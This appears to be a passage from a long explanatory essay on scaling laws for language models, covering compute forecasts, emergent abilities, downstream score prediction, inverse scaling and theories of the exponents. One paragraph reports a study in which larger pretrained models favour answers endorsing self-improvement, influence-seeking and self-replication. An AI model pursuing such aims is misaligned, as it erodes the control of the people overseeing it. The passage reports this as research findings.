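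Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They start by training a fairly shallow network, then copy its middle layers partway through and continue with the deeper one. They also rescale the signal that passes between groups of layers and add back the output of the early layers. In an ordinary transformer, each layer adds its result to a running signal that keeps growing, so later layers change it less and less.

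An ordinary transformer needed 1.30 times as much compute as this design to reach the same loss at 10¹⁸ operations, and 1.55 times as much at 10²⁰. If the design had changed only the scaling law's coefficient, that advantage would have stayed constant. The team then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times the compute of any run in the fit, and its loss was 0.03 below the forecast. They expect the advantage to reach 2.7 times at 10²⁵ operations, but that is another long extrapolation.

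This is good evidence that design can change the exponent, though the change is small. The advantage grew by about 9 percent for each tenfold increase in compute. The gain in the exponent disappeared when Chen and colleagues took a network that had only the rescaling step and trained it with the settings they had tuned for the ordinary transformer. Earlier researchers who found that design affects only the coefficient may sometimes have trained their networks with the wrong settings.

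### What has to go right before the curve is smooth

People tried bigger networks in the 1990s without finding curves like these. Smooth scaling appears only when nothing else limits the model.

The training objective has to keep rewarding improvement. Next-token prediction does this well because the loss keeps falling as the model's probabilities approach the true ones. A network that classifies photographs can get nearly all its training labels right, after which it has little more to learn from them.

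The training text has to contain patterns of every degree of rarity, each repeated in enough different wordings that learning the pattern works better than memorising the examples. When Chen and colleagues trained models for ten passes over the same 100 million tokens, the loss on unseen text fell as the models grew, then began to rise because the bigger models were memorising.

As a network gets deeper, usable signals still have to pass through all its layers, and the optimiser has to keep making progress when those signals are noisy. AdamW, a standard optimiser, scales each adjustment by a running average of recent ones. Porian and colleagues found that a common setting makes this average too short when batches are small, and that the best learning rates followed a clear trend only after they lengthened it. At the largest scale, engineers also have to keep thousands of chips working together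 and prevent failures or rounding errors from spoiling the run.

A failure in any of these looks like a failure of scaling. Porian and colleagues found that a power law with a floor extrapolated well for their fully tuned set-up and badly for the others. They suggest that a predictable trend is itself a sign of good settings. Baidu's researchers had assumed the same when they retuned runs that departed from the trend.

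### How far beyond the data a forecast can go

The next table compares the fits. The compute exponent describes how the reducible loss falls as compute grows when model size and amount of text are in the best proportion. For the first two rows, it is the product of the size and data exponents divided by their sum.

| Fit | Exponent for compute | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, as published | 0.15 | about 70 |
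| Chinchilla, refitted in *Chinchilla Scaling* | 0.18 | about 20 |
| Porian and colleagues, tuned | about 0.10 | 11 to 22 |
| Ardalani and colleagues, five filtered datasets | 0.10 to 0.13 | differs widely between datasets |
| Liu and Gore, exponents fixed by theory | 0.17 | depends on the coefficients |

In every case the loss falls smoothly with diminishing returns, and the compute exponent lies between 0.10 and 0.18. That range is wide, because halving the reducible loss takes about 50 times the compute at an exponent of 0.18 and about 1,000 times at 0.10. The coefficients and the best ratio of text to parameters vary much more. Chen and colleagues found that their ordinary transformer did best with only 5 tokens per parameter, while their growing networks did best with 7 or 8.

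The refitted Chinchilla formula implies that, at Gopher's compute budget, a token-to-parameter ratio that is off by a factor of four is only about as bad as wasting a sixth of the compute. Being off by a factor of 100, the largest disagreement between the Meta and Chinchilla formulas, is like wasting four fifths of it. A company can safely start from the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but it should measure its own ratio before an expensive run.

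Even with a fixed recipe, the data may not determine how the curve continues beyond the measured range. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to four published sets of runs in the usual way, then searched for other values of its five constants that matched the runs at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, these alternatives gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. More careful fitting does not always help. In an artificial example, two fits that were both within 1 percent of the best possible score differed by a factor of 75.

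These gaps are less alarming when stated as loss. Suppose the reducible loss is 0.20 and the compute exponent is 0.18. Fourteen times the compute would then lower the loss by less than 0.08, or about 4 percent of a total loss of 2.02. Because the curve is so flat at large scale, two forecasters can nearly agree on the next model's loss while disagreeing enormously about how much compute it would take to lower that loss slightly.

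That helps reconcile these warnings with OpenAI's accurate forecast of GPT-4's loss, which came from a curve defined by three numbers. Videau and colleagues say leading laboratories rely almost entirely on curves of this kind, which predict loss from compute alone, with the ratio of text to parameters held fixed.

A second public test had a similar result. The open research community Marin trained 88 models with a single recipe, Delphi. *Meta Models* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula, fitted to the 81 smaller runs, missed the loss of the seven largest by 0.149 on average. The largest of the seven used 333 times the compute of any run in the fit. The Delphi team's forecast missed by only 0.018. An error of 0.149 is larger than the loss reduction from a tenfold increase in compute at the bottom of the first section's table, so a standard formula can fail badly on a recipe that its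 developers forecast well.

Mlodozeniec and Frei recommend reporting the full range of forecasts consistent with the data instead of a single line. That range may be narrow enough to plan a budget around when forecasting the loss of the next model trained with the same recipe. But when forecasting the compute needed to reach a target loss that requires extrapolating several hundred times beyond the data, the range can include both runs that a company can afford and runs that nobody can.

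## Does lower prediction error mean greater ability?

A team that keeps its recipe fixed can forecast the loss of its next model closely. Its customers want to know whether the model can add up an invoice or repair a program, but the loss is an average over all text and contains very little information about any one skill. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a digit in the answer to a sum, and a model gives the right digit a probability of 0.1. If the next model raises that probability to nearly 1, its loss falls by only 0.00023. Even the Delphi team's good forecast missed by 0.018, about 80 times as much, so nobody could tell from the loss alone that the new model had learned arithmetic.

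### Sudden jumps

Many skills also seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and they concluded that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models.

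On short arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters and 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump, but at 68 billion parameters and 10²³ operations. On the MMLU exam questions, models of about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while those with 70 to 280 billion did far better. Prompting a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only above roughly 100 billion parameters.

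People can misjudge what scale will do, as they did with the Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Its developers suspected that the problem was its design, which reads only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the left-to-right design and beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

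### All-or-nothing scoring

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

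| Probability of getting each token right | Average number right out of ten | Answers with all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2.8% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

The model improves steadily in the second column, but in the third it seems to have no ability and then to gain it suddenly. On a test with 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero, although it gets half the tokens right.

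Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on the GPT-3 models that the public could query, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. They first rescored the same answers by the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to correct each one, and the jumps turned into gradual improvement. They then went back to all-or-nothing scoring with many more questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. The models had 0.35, 1.3, 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the curve also had no points between 6.7 and 175 billion.

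"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used published results from BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, to study other teams' models that were not open to the public. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities claimed there appeared under two scores. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the right option first in a multiple-choice question. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities on purpose in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

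### What the debate left open

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some claimed emergent abilities were products of the analysis, not that language models cannot have them. Wei and colleagues had considered in 2022 whether scoring explained the sudden jumps in ability. They found that explanation incomplete because they also saw jumps on multiple-choice questions, where small errors cannot accumulate over a long answer. On six tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers was falling while the scores were still at chance, but they could not tell from this when the scores would start to rise.

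For multiple-choice questions, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that a model may raise the probability of the right option for a long time before that option becomes the most likely. When they replaced the usual score for LaMDA with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, the jumps disappeared.

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Zhengxiao Du and colleagues object that a model's Brier score can improve without the model getting any better at answering the questions. Suppose each question has four options, and each option is right equally often. A model that always puts all its probability on option A gets an average Brier score of 1.5, and a model that gives every option 0.25 gets 0.75, which is much better. But both models ignore the question. The second has only learned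 to spread its probability evenly, and a smooth curve made of such gains doesn't show that the ability was there all along. This seems to me the best of the objections, and it means smooth scores need as much scrutiny as jumpy ones.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that some of the jumps remained when researchers changed the scoring method, including those on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders) and translation from the phonetic alphabet.

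An invoice total with one wrong digit out of ten is unusable, so its recipient cares whether the whole total is correct. Someone who could forecast per-token accuracy on invoices could estimate roughly when the totals would become usable. But scaling laws for loss forecast the average loss over all text, so researchers have had to build separate laws for specific tasks.

### Forecasting scores

Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, went through the loss. They forecast a model's loss from its compute, then converted the loss L into an error rate with a curve fitted to smaller models:

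$$\text{Err}(L) = \epsilon - k\,e^{-\gamma L}$$

Here ε is the error rate of a very bad model, and k and γ set how quickly the error rate drops as the loss falls. The team trained 104 models on three collections of web text. It then forecast the results of models with 6.9 billion parameters from runs that used at most a twentieth as much compute. The table shows how far off each forecast was, as a percentage of the actual error rate.

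| Training text | Average of 17 tasks | ARC-Easy (school science questions) | HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 0.14% | 29% | 80% |
| RedPajama | 0.05% | 5% | 26% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.9% | 26% | 82% |

The forecasts of the average are very accurate, but many of the forecasts for single tasks are useless, presumably because misses in opposite directions cancel out in the average. Some of the accuracy was also luck. When Gadre and colleagues left one model, with 1.4 billion parameters, out of the fit, the error rose from 0.05 percent to 10.6 percent. They had also picked the 17 tasks from a list of 46, keeping those on which a small model already beat chance by at least ten percentage points. That is a reasonable way to avoid measuring noise, but it leaves out tasks on which performance might still jump.

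In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined all 46 tasks. Only 18, or 39 percent, improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores were noisy, had no trend, changed direction, got worse or jumped suddenly. The pattern could also depend on the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' models but closely followed a scaling law in another team's, which were tested with a different number of answer choices. All the models were small by current standards, so I would not generalize the 39 percent to all language models, but the result is a good reason not to assume that a task will follow a scaling law.

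A more optimistic result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and fitted scores directly to training compute, holding the number of training tokens per parameter at 20. Their law has two adjustable numbers, A and α, for each test:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

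Q is the share of questions the model gets right, rescaled for multiple-choice tests so that guessing scores zero, and C is the compute.

The ten-token example leads to the same formula. If the loss per token follows a power law with no floor, the negative logarithm of the chance of getting all ten tokens right is ten times that loss, so it also follows a power law. OpenAI used a similar curve to forecast GPT-4's programming scores. Krajewski and colleagues do not explain why the formula fits such different kinds of tests.

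The law contains no jump, but it can appear to. In an invented example, α is 0.2 and a model starts with 1 percent of answers right. Successive tenfold increases in compute then raise the score to 5, 16, 31, 48 and 63 percent. In the middle of this climb, each tenfold increase adds 15 to 17 points. That fits Altman's rule about intelligence and the logarithm of resources, but on any one test the rule holds only for a while, because the gains are smaller at both ends.

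Krajewski and colleagues trained models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens. They fitted the law to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and used it to predict scores for runs up to 6.7 times larger. Over 12 tests, the predictions were off by an average of two percentage points. The error was half a point on a set of science questions and 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their comparison, predicting scores directly gave a relative error of about 2 percent, against more than 6 percent for methods that forecast the loss first. In those methods, errors in the loss forecast carry over into the score forecast.

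An extrapolation of 6.7 times is short, though, compared with OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss from runs at least 10,000 times smaller. The Apple team also dropped runs that scored within five points of chance, because they disturbed the fit, and found that the law became reliable only above an amount of compute that varied by test. The law therefore describes how an ability grows after it appears, but is little help in predicting when it will appear. The training text also matters, as models that the team trained only on C4, which is general web text, stayed at chance on programming and mathematics.

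### The best score a budget can buy

People rarely use a model straight from pretraining, and later training can change its scores a great deal while hardly changing its pretraining compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, therefore asked what scores the best models reach after this extra training. They collected results for about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026. For each test, they fitted an S-shaped curve of score against pretraining compute, so that 98 percent of models with a given compute score below the curve. The table shows the score on each curve at 10²⁴ operations, about three times GPT-3's compute.

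| Test | Attainable score | Did the curve hold for later models? |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 83% | less well in the earliest period |
| BBH (varied reasoning puzzles) | 70% | yes |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 56% | yes |
| MATH, hardest level (competition problems) | 54% | no, it kept rising |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 54% | yes |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 42% | yes |

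Zhang and colleagues tested whether the curves last by fitting each one to models from one period and checking it against models from the next. On four of the six tests, the share of models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the target. The fitted curves missed by 2.2 points on average, a modest improvement on a flat line that ignored compute, which missed by 3.6.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, during the years they studied, the best score of models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3 to 94 percent on the hardest MATH problems and from 15 to 52 percent on MMLU-Pro, which requires knowing many facts. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, so a planner who had trusted the 54 percent in the table would have greatly underestimated the best mathematics score. The two estimates come from different fits, but the gap is far too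 large for that to explain it. Larger models still have a clear advantage on knowledge, but better training methods have let small models reach mathematics scores that had seemed to require scale.

Scores on different tests are also somewhat correlated. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) starts from the hypothesis that a few shared capabilities determine most scores, and that families of models differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities. Zhang and colleagues found that three underlying factors account for about 95 percent of the variation across their six tests, and that only the largest factor clearly rises with compute. This is some evidence, though from only six tests, against Rushing and Gomez-Lavin's view that language models' scores lack the common pattern found in human IQ tests.

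### Differences that the average hides

Average prediction error can also fall without benefiting everyone equally. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025), Held, Hall and colleagues trained 255 models on three collections of text and fitted a power law to the ratio between the losses on two kinds of test material. As compute grows, the gap closes if the exponent is negative and widens if it is positive.

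On MMLU, the gaps between subjects narrowed with scale. With one of the collections, the models' loss on humanities questions was 29 percent higher than on science and engineering at 10¹⁸ operations, but within 5 percent at 10²⁰. The models also got better at every variety of English, but the gap with American English shrank slightly for Canadian writing, stayed about the same for Singaporean, and grew for Nigerian and Sri Lankan. Across ten varieties, the models improved faster on those from countries with more English speakers online (a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84). The changes in the gaps are small, under 1 percent for each tenfold increase in compute, but more scale widened them for the people who were already behind.

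Held and colleagues also tested models on questions about risky AI behaviour. As compute grew, the models gave more probability to answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication, while answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction stayed flat or became less likely. The models had only been pretrained, with at most a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute, so the result shows which statements they treat as more likely and is weak evidence of what a deployed agent would do.

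Their work on test formats is relevant to the older dispute, since MMLU was one of Wei and colleagues' examples of emergence. When models had to answer with only the letter of an option, compute explained 28 percent of the variation in their loss on MMLU. When the team scored the letter together with the full text of the option, compute explained 61 percent, and the highest accuracy hardly changed. Part of the unpredictability therefore came from the test format.

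### Tasks on which larger models do worse

Larger models also do worse on some tasks. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie et al., 2023) presents 11 such tasks, collected through a public contest, and suggests four causes: a model may repeat memorised text instead of following instructions, imitate bad patterns in its training text, solve an easier task that resembles the real one, or be misled by correct examples in the prompt.

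Hindsight Neglect, a task mentioned in OpenAI's report on GPT-4, uses misleading examples. The model reads about a bet and has to say whether taking it was a good decision. Someone who accepts a 90 percent chance of losing $100 for a 10 percent chance of winning $5 has decided badly, even if they win. But in the prompt's examples, good bets always win and bad bets always lose. A model that is good at spotting patterns therefore learns to judge by the result, and does worse than a small model that has learned nothing from the examples.

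Several of these trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested still larger models and found that performance on six of the 11 tasks fell and then rose as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, all 11 curves became flat or U-shaped. Extrapolating from a decline can fail, as it did for GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, and so can extrapolating from the flat part of Wei and colleagues' curves.

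Smaller reversals remain. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that larger models do worse than smaller ones on between 3.9 and 11.3 percent of the problems in ordinary benchmarks, and that this holds within several families of models. The effect on those problems is very large, but that is expected because the researchers measured it only on problems that show it. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports that more compute at the time of answering can also do harm, using tasks built for the study on which models get less accurate when they reason for longer.

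### How far ability can be forecast

Loss is a better guide to ability when the training text stays the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a 2025 finding by Mayilvahanan and others that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same capabilities, even if they differ in size, design or tokenizer. If that is right, each loss corresponds to a definite set of abilities, but people can find out which ones only by training a model to that loss. But *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with almost identical losses differed substantially on tasks. It also points out that earlier attempts at scaling laws for test scores had not been tried on hard reasoning tests such as olympiad programming, which people now care about most.

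Some of the uncertainty may be impossible to remove. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that, among the public Pythia models, whether a model of a given size has an ability depends partly on the random numbers it started from and varies from one training step to another. Near a threshold, then, a forecaster could offer at most a probability.

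It may also be possible to forecast scores without a scaling law. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network trained on the records of publicly released models to predict how scores on 66 tasks would develop. Its average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula, and it also worked on tasks and model families absent from its training data. Such forecasts are useful to engineers, but they don't explain why scores improve on one task and not another, so they won't satisfy anyone who thinks the field lacks explanations.

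On this evidence, a developer can forecast a model's average score across many tests well. Forecasts for a single test are decent if smaller models do clearly better than chance, the training recipe stays the same and the new model uses only several times more compute than they did. The best attainable score on knowledge-heavy tests seems fairly stable for a given amount of compute. For mathematics and other reasoning, a forecast from pretraining compute goes out of date when someone finds a better way to train.

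Forecasts are weakest for abilities that smaller models do not show at all, including some dangerous ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of these models, warns that if a small increase in scale or training time can bring out a new capability, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one. If a model scores no better than chance on a test of designing a pathogen, for example, its developer learns that this model can't do it, but not much about whether the next model will be able to.

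## Is there a theory that explains the curves?

Someone who knew why loss falls as a power law could calculate the exponent before training anything and say where the law will stop holding. Nobody can do this yet for a commercial language model, but several groups have proposed explanations, and some of these make testable numerical predictions.

Some explanations attribute the power law to the structure of text, which would mean a company could get a steeper curve by choosing different text. Others attribute it to how networks represent information and learn, which would make the slope about the same for any text a model is likely to see. Better text or a better training recipe could then lower the curve, but only a new kind of network could make it steeper.

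### Skills of every rarity

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Eric Michaud and three colleagues picture a language model as learning a long list of separate skills, such as closing a bracket or naming the capital of Chad. The model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most common ones first. Suppose the skill at place k on the list comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(a+1), and that lacking a skill costs the same extra loss each time it comes up. After the model has learned n skills, the reducible loss is proportional to the total frequency of all the skills it still lacks:

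$$\sum_{k>n} k^{-(a+1)} \approx \int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk = \frac{n^{-a}}{a}$$

The reducible loss therefore falls as n^−a. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to the size of the model, and a is the size exponent. If a is one third, a model with ten times as many skills has 46 percent as much reducible loss.

This would explain how abilities can appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. Each skill is learned all at once, but there are so many skills, and each affects the average loss so little, that the individual jumps don't show in the loss curve.

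The same reasoning gives a scaling law for the amount of text if a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it. In D tokens, the rarest skill that appears often enough has a rank n proportional to D^(1/(a+1)), so the loss falls as D^(−a/(a+1)). The data exponent should then be smaller than the size exponent. Hoffmann and colleagues' published size exponent of 0.34 implies a data exponent of 0.25, not far from their 0.28. But the later refit put the data exponent at 0.37, above the size exponent of 0.35, which this version of the theory rules out.

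The bigger difficulty is that nobody has a list of the skills. Michaud and colleagues looked for one by grouping tokens that pull a small model's parameters in similar directions, and tentatively found that the groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law matching the scaling exponent for language models. But that exponent came from a fit without an irreducible loss. When Barkeshli and colleagues added one for the same Pythia models, the exponent nearly doubled, so it is hard to know how much the match supports the theory.

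### The dimension of the data

A second explanation is geometric. A photograph of a face contains millions of numbers, but photographs of the same face differ mainly in a few respects, such as the angle and the light. The possible photographs therefore lie on a surface with few dimensions, called a manifold, inside a space with millions. In *Scaling Laws from the Data Manifold Dimension*, Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling study, argue that the manifold's dimension, d, determines the exponent.

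A model with N parameters can divide the surface into a number of small regions proportional to N. In d dimensions, the width of each region is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the model draws a flat patch over each region, its error at a point grows as the square of that width, and the squared error as the fourth power, so the loss falls as N^(−4/d). With two dimensions, ten times as many parameters cut the loss by a factor of 100. With 12 dimensions, they cut it by about half, which is roughly what a size exponent of 0.34 implies. Kaplan's exponent of 0.076, fitted without a floor, would imply about 53 dimensions.

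Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula on networks trained to imitate other networks, where they could set the dimension themselves. Yasaman Bahri, Sharma, Kaplan and others then distinguished two kinds of error in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. Some error comes from random variation in a finite sample or a finite network, and falls with an exponent of 1 whatever the data. The rest comes from approximating the surface too coarsely, and its exponent depends on the data.

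Text doesn't obviously lie on a manifold, since it is a string of separate tokens and nothing lies halfway between "tea" and "coffee". A network turns tokens into points in a space, so there may be a manifold inside the model, but its dimension would depend partly on the network and couldn't be measured from the text beforehand.

### Predicting an exponent from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026), Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues measured two properties of text and calculated the data exponent from them.

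The first property is how much seeing more of the preceding text reduces a reader's uncertainty about the next token. Each extra token helps less than the one before. The team assumes that the avoidable part of the uncertainty falls as n^−γ, where n is the number of preceding tokens the reader can see.

The second is how quickly the connection between two tokens fades with distance. Seeing "doctor" changes the odds of "patient" a few words later, but hardly changes them a page later. They found that the strongest such connection at distance n weakens as n^−β.

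A model has to pick out these connections from a finite text, in which some tokens appear near each other by chance. In P tokens, the chance effects have a size of about P^(−1/2). A connection at distance n stands out only if n^−β is larger than that, which means that n has to be less than about P^(1/(2β)). This is the model's horizon, the furthest back it can usefully look. The loss above the floor is then the avoidable uncertainty left for a reader who sees only that far:

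$$L - L_\infty \propto \left(P^{1/(2\beta)}\right)^{-\gamma} = P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

The argument assumes that the network quickly learns to use everything inside its horizon. The team checked this for distances of up to 12 tokens and found that the loss at those distances approached its limit faster than the overall loss fell.

| | TinyStories (short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | WikiText (Wikipedia articles) |
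|---|---|---|
| γ, for uncertainty | 0.325 | 0.265 |
| β, for connections | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Predicted data exponent | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Exponent fitted to the first eight points of the learning curve | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text extends the horizon by a factor of 3.7 and should cut the loss by about 35 percent. The prediction also passes a more demanding test. The loss follows a different curve with 5 tokens of context than with 50, but when the team rescaled the amount of text by n^(2β) and the loss by n^γ, the curves for different context lengths n nearly coincided.

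Cagnetta and colleagues say that their theory has no free parameters. They did not adjust γ or β to fit the learning curves, but they did have to make choices in measuring them. Counting can't give the uncertainty after a long passage, because almost every long passage occurs only once, so they estimated γ from the losses of trained networks. Several network designs gave nearly the same value, which is reassuring. For WikiText, the central value of γ rests on the first three points of a curve, and β describes only distances up to about 32 tokens, beyond which the connections fade at a different rate. When they trained a LLaMA-type network on TinyStories, the curves coincided best when β was around 0.65. Taken literally, that value would predict an exponent of 0.25, but the measured exponent still agreed with 0.185.

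The experiments were also small. The standard network had about 98 million parameters and the largest GPT-2-type model had 600 million. Even with all the available text, the horizon reached only a few tens of tokens. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at a time, and the team says nobody knows whether the argument carries over to them.

The theory concerns the loss above the floor, but the fits appear to use the whole loss, which complicates any comparison with other work. As the first section showed, using the whole loss lowers the measured exponent, multiplying it by the reducible share of the loss. If 56 percent of the loss on TinyStories were reducible, a measured exponent of 0.185 would mean a true one of about a third.

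### Power laws from text that has none

If power laws in the loss come from power laws in the data, they should disappear when the data has none. Barkeshli and colleagues made such data by joining random pairs of 8,192 points with about 53,000 lines, then generating sequences by moving from point to point, choosing each available line with equal probability. Every point is about as common as any other, and the correlation between two positions in a sequence falls exponentially with the distance between them, which is faster than any power law. The researchers then trained a small transformer to predict each next point.

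The loss still fell as a power law, with an exponent of about 1.03 for model size and about 0.75 for the amount of data. The best exponential curve fitted several times worse for model size and about 24 times worse for the amount of data.

Supporters of the data accounts can reasonably reply that a power law in D was to be expected. To predict the walk, the model only has to learn a table of probabilities, and estimating such a table by counting gives an error that falls as 1/D, because chance fluctuations average out. This is Bahri and colleagues' first kind of error. Surprisingly, the transformer learned more slowly than counting would. The result for model size is harder to explain away, since the counting argument doesn't cover it.

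The team then made the data gradually more like language. The simplest version was generated only from "bigram" frequencies, which record how often one token follows another in real text. The next two were text written by transformers with one layer and with two, and the last was real text from educational web pages. The table gives the exponents for two-layer transformers.

| Training data | Estimated floor | Size exponent | Data exponent |
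|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram text | 5.40 | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Written by a one-layer transformer | 4.04 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Written by a two-layer transformer | 3.81 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real text | 3.18 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

In this experiment, the size exponent falls by half as the text becomes richer, while the data exponent hardly changes. Yet Cagnetta and colleagues say that the data exponent depends on the text, and they make no prediction about the size exponent.

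### One third, one third and one sixth

Liu and Gore are physicists at MIT who take the second view furthest. They divide the reducible loss into three penalties and trace each to a general feature of today's networks:

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_m}{m} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell}$$

L₀ is the irreducible loss. The width m is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token at each layer, and the depth ℓ is the number of layers. The training time τ is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, because a higher learning rate moves the model further in each step.

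The time penalty comes from the softmax, the function that turns a model's scores into probabilities. Text contains many places where the next token is nearly certain. As the model gets close to the right answer there, changing the scores affects the loss less and less, so each training step adjusts the model less. Under the simplest training method, the loss falls at a rate proportional to the square of the gradient, which is the slope that training follows downhill. A one-third law therefore means that the gradient is proportional to the square of the remaining penalty. By the time the penalty has halved, it is falling 16 times more slowly and training has run eight times as long.

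Width matters because models represent far more concepts than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. The directions for different concepts have to overlap, so each concept interferes with others. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so doubling the width halves the interference.

Depth matters because the layers seem to make similar small corrections instead of each doing a distinct job. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, so averaging ℓ estimates gives 1/ℓ of the squared error of a single estimate. If the layers were successive steps in a smooth process, the penalty for having only ℓ layers would fall as 1/ℓ³. Liu and Gore think the evidence favours 1/ℓ.

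The familiar scaling laws follow with some algebra. A transformer has about N = 12m²ℓ parameters, so widening it by one percent, with N fixed, means giving up two percent of its depth. That cuts the width penalty by one percent and raises the depth penalty by two percent. At the best shape the two changes cancel, so the width penalty must be twice the depth penalty:

$$\frac{c_m}{m} = \frac{2c_\ell}{\ell}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{m}{\ell} = \frac{c_m}{2c_\ell}$$

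The best ratio of width to depth is therefore the same for models of every size. If m and ℓ grow together, N grows as the cube of either, and both penalties fall as N^(−1/3). In ordinary pretraining the model sees each token once, so training time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, and

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_D}{D^{1/3}} + \frac{c_N}{N^{1/3}}$$

This is Hoffmann and colleagues' formula with both exponents set to a third. With compute fixed at C = 6ND, one percent more parameters costs one percent of the text, so the best split makes the two penalties equal. That fixes the ratio of text to parameters, and N and D both grow as C^(1/2). The reducible loss then falls as the cube root of the square root of compute:

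$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_C}{C^{1/6}}$$

Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times the compute. When compute is split in the best way among training, width and depth, half of the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth.

If the exponents can't change, engineers can improve only the coefficients. Even so, lowering c_C by 10 percent reduces the loss as much as using 1.9 times the compute.

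### How well the fits support it

Liu and Gore tested the formula on three families of models, two of them trained by other teams for scaling studies. They mostly fixed the exponents at the theoretical values and fitted the coefficients, but as a check they also let the exponents vary.

| Models | Data used | Exponents when free to vary | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | eight models, 70 million to 12 billion parameters | time 0.31 to 0.37 | 0.33 |
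| Chinchilla | 235 of 245 reconstructed runs | width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, text 0.34 ± 0.01 | 1, 1, 0.33 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | size 0.30 ± 0.01, text 0.35 ± 0.01 | 0.33, 0.33 |

The text and time exponents are close to a third in all three families, which is the best evidence for the theory. The evidence on width and depth is weaker. For the Pythia models, it comes from fitting a formula with three adjustable numbers to six final losses. The Chinchilla width exponent and the Farseer size exponent are two or three standard errors from the prediction.

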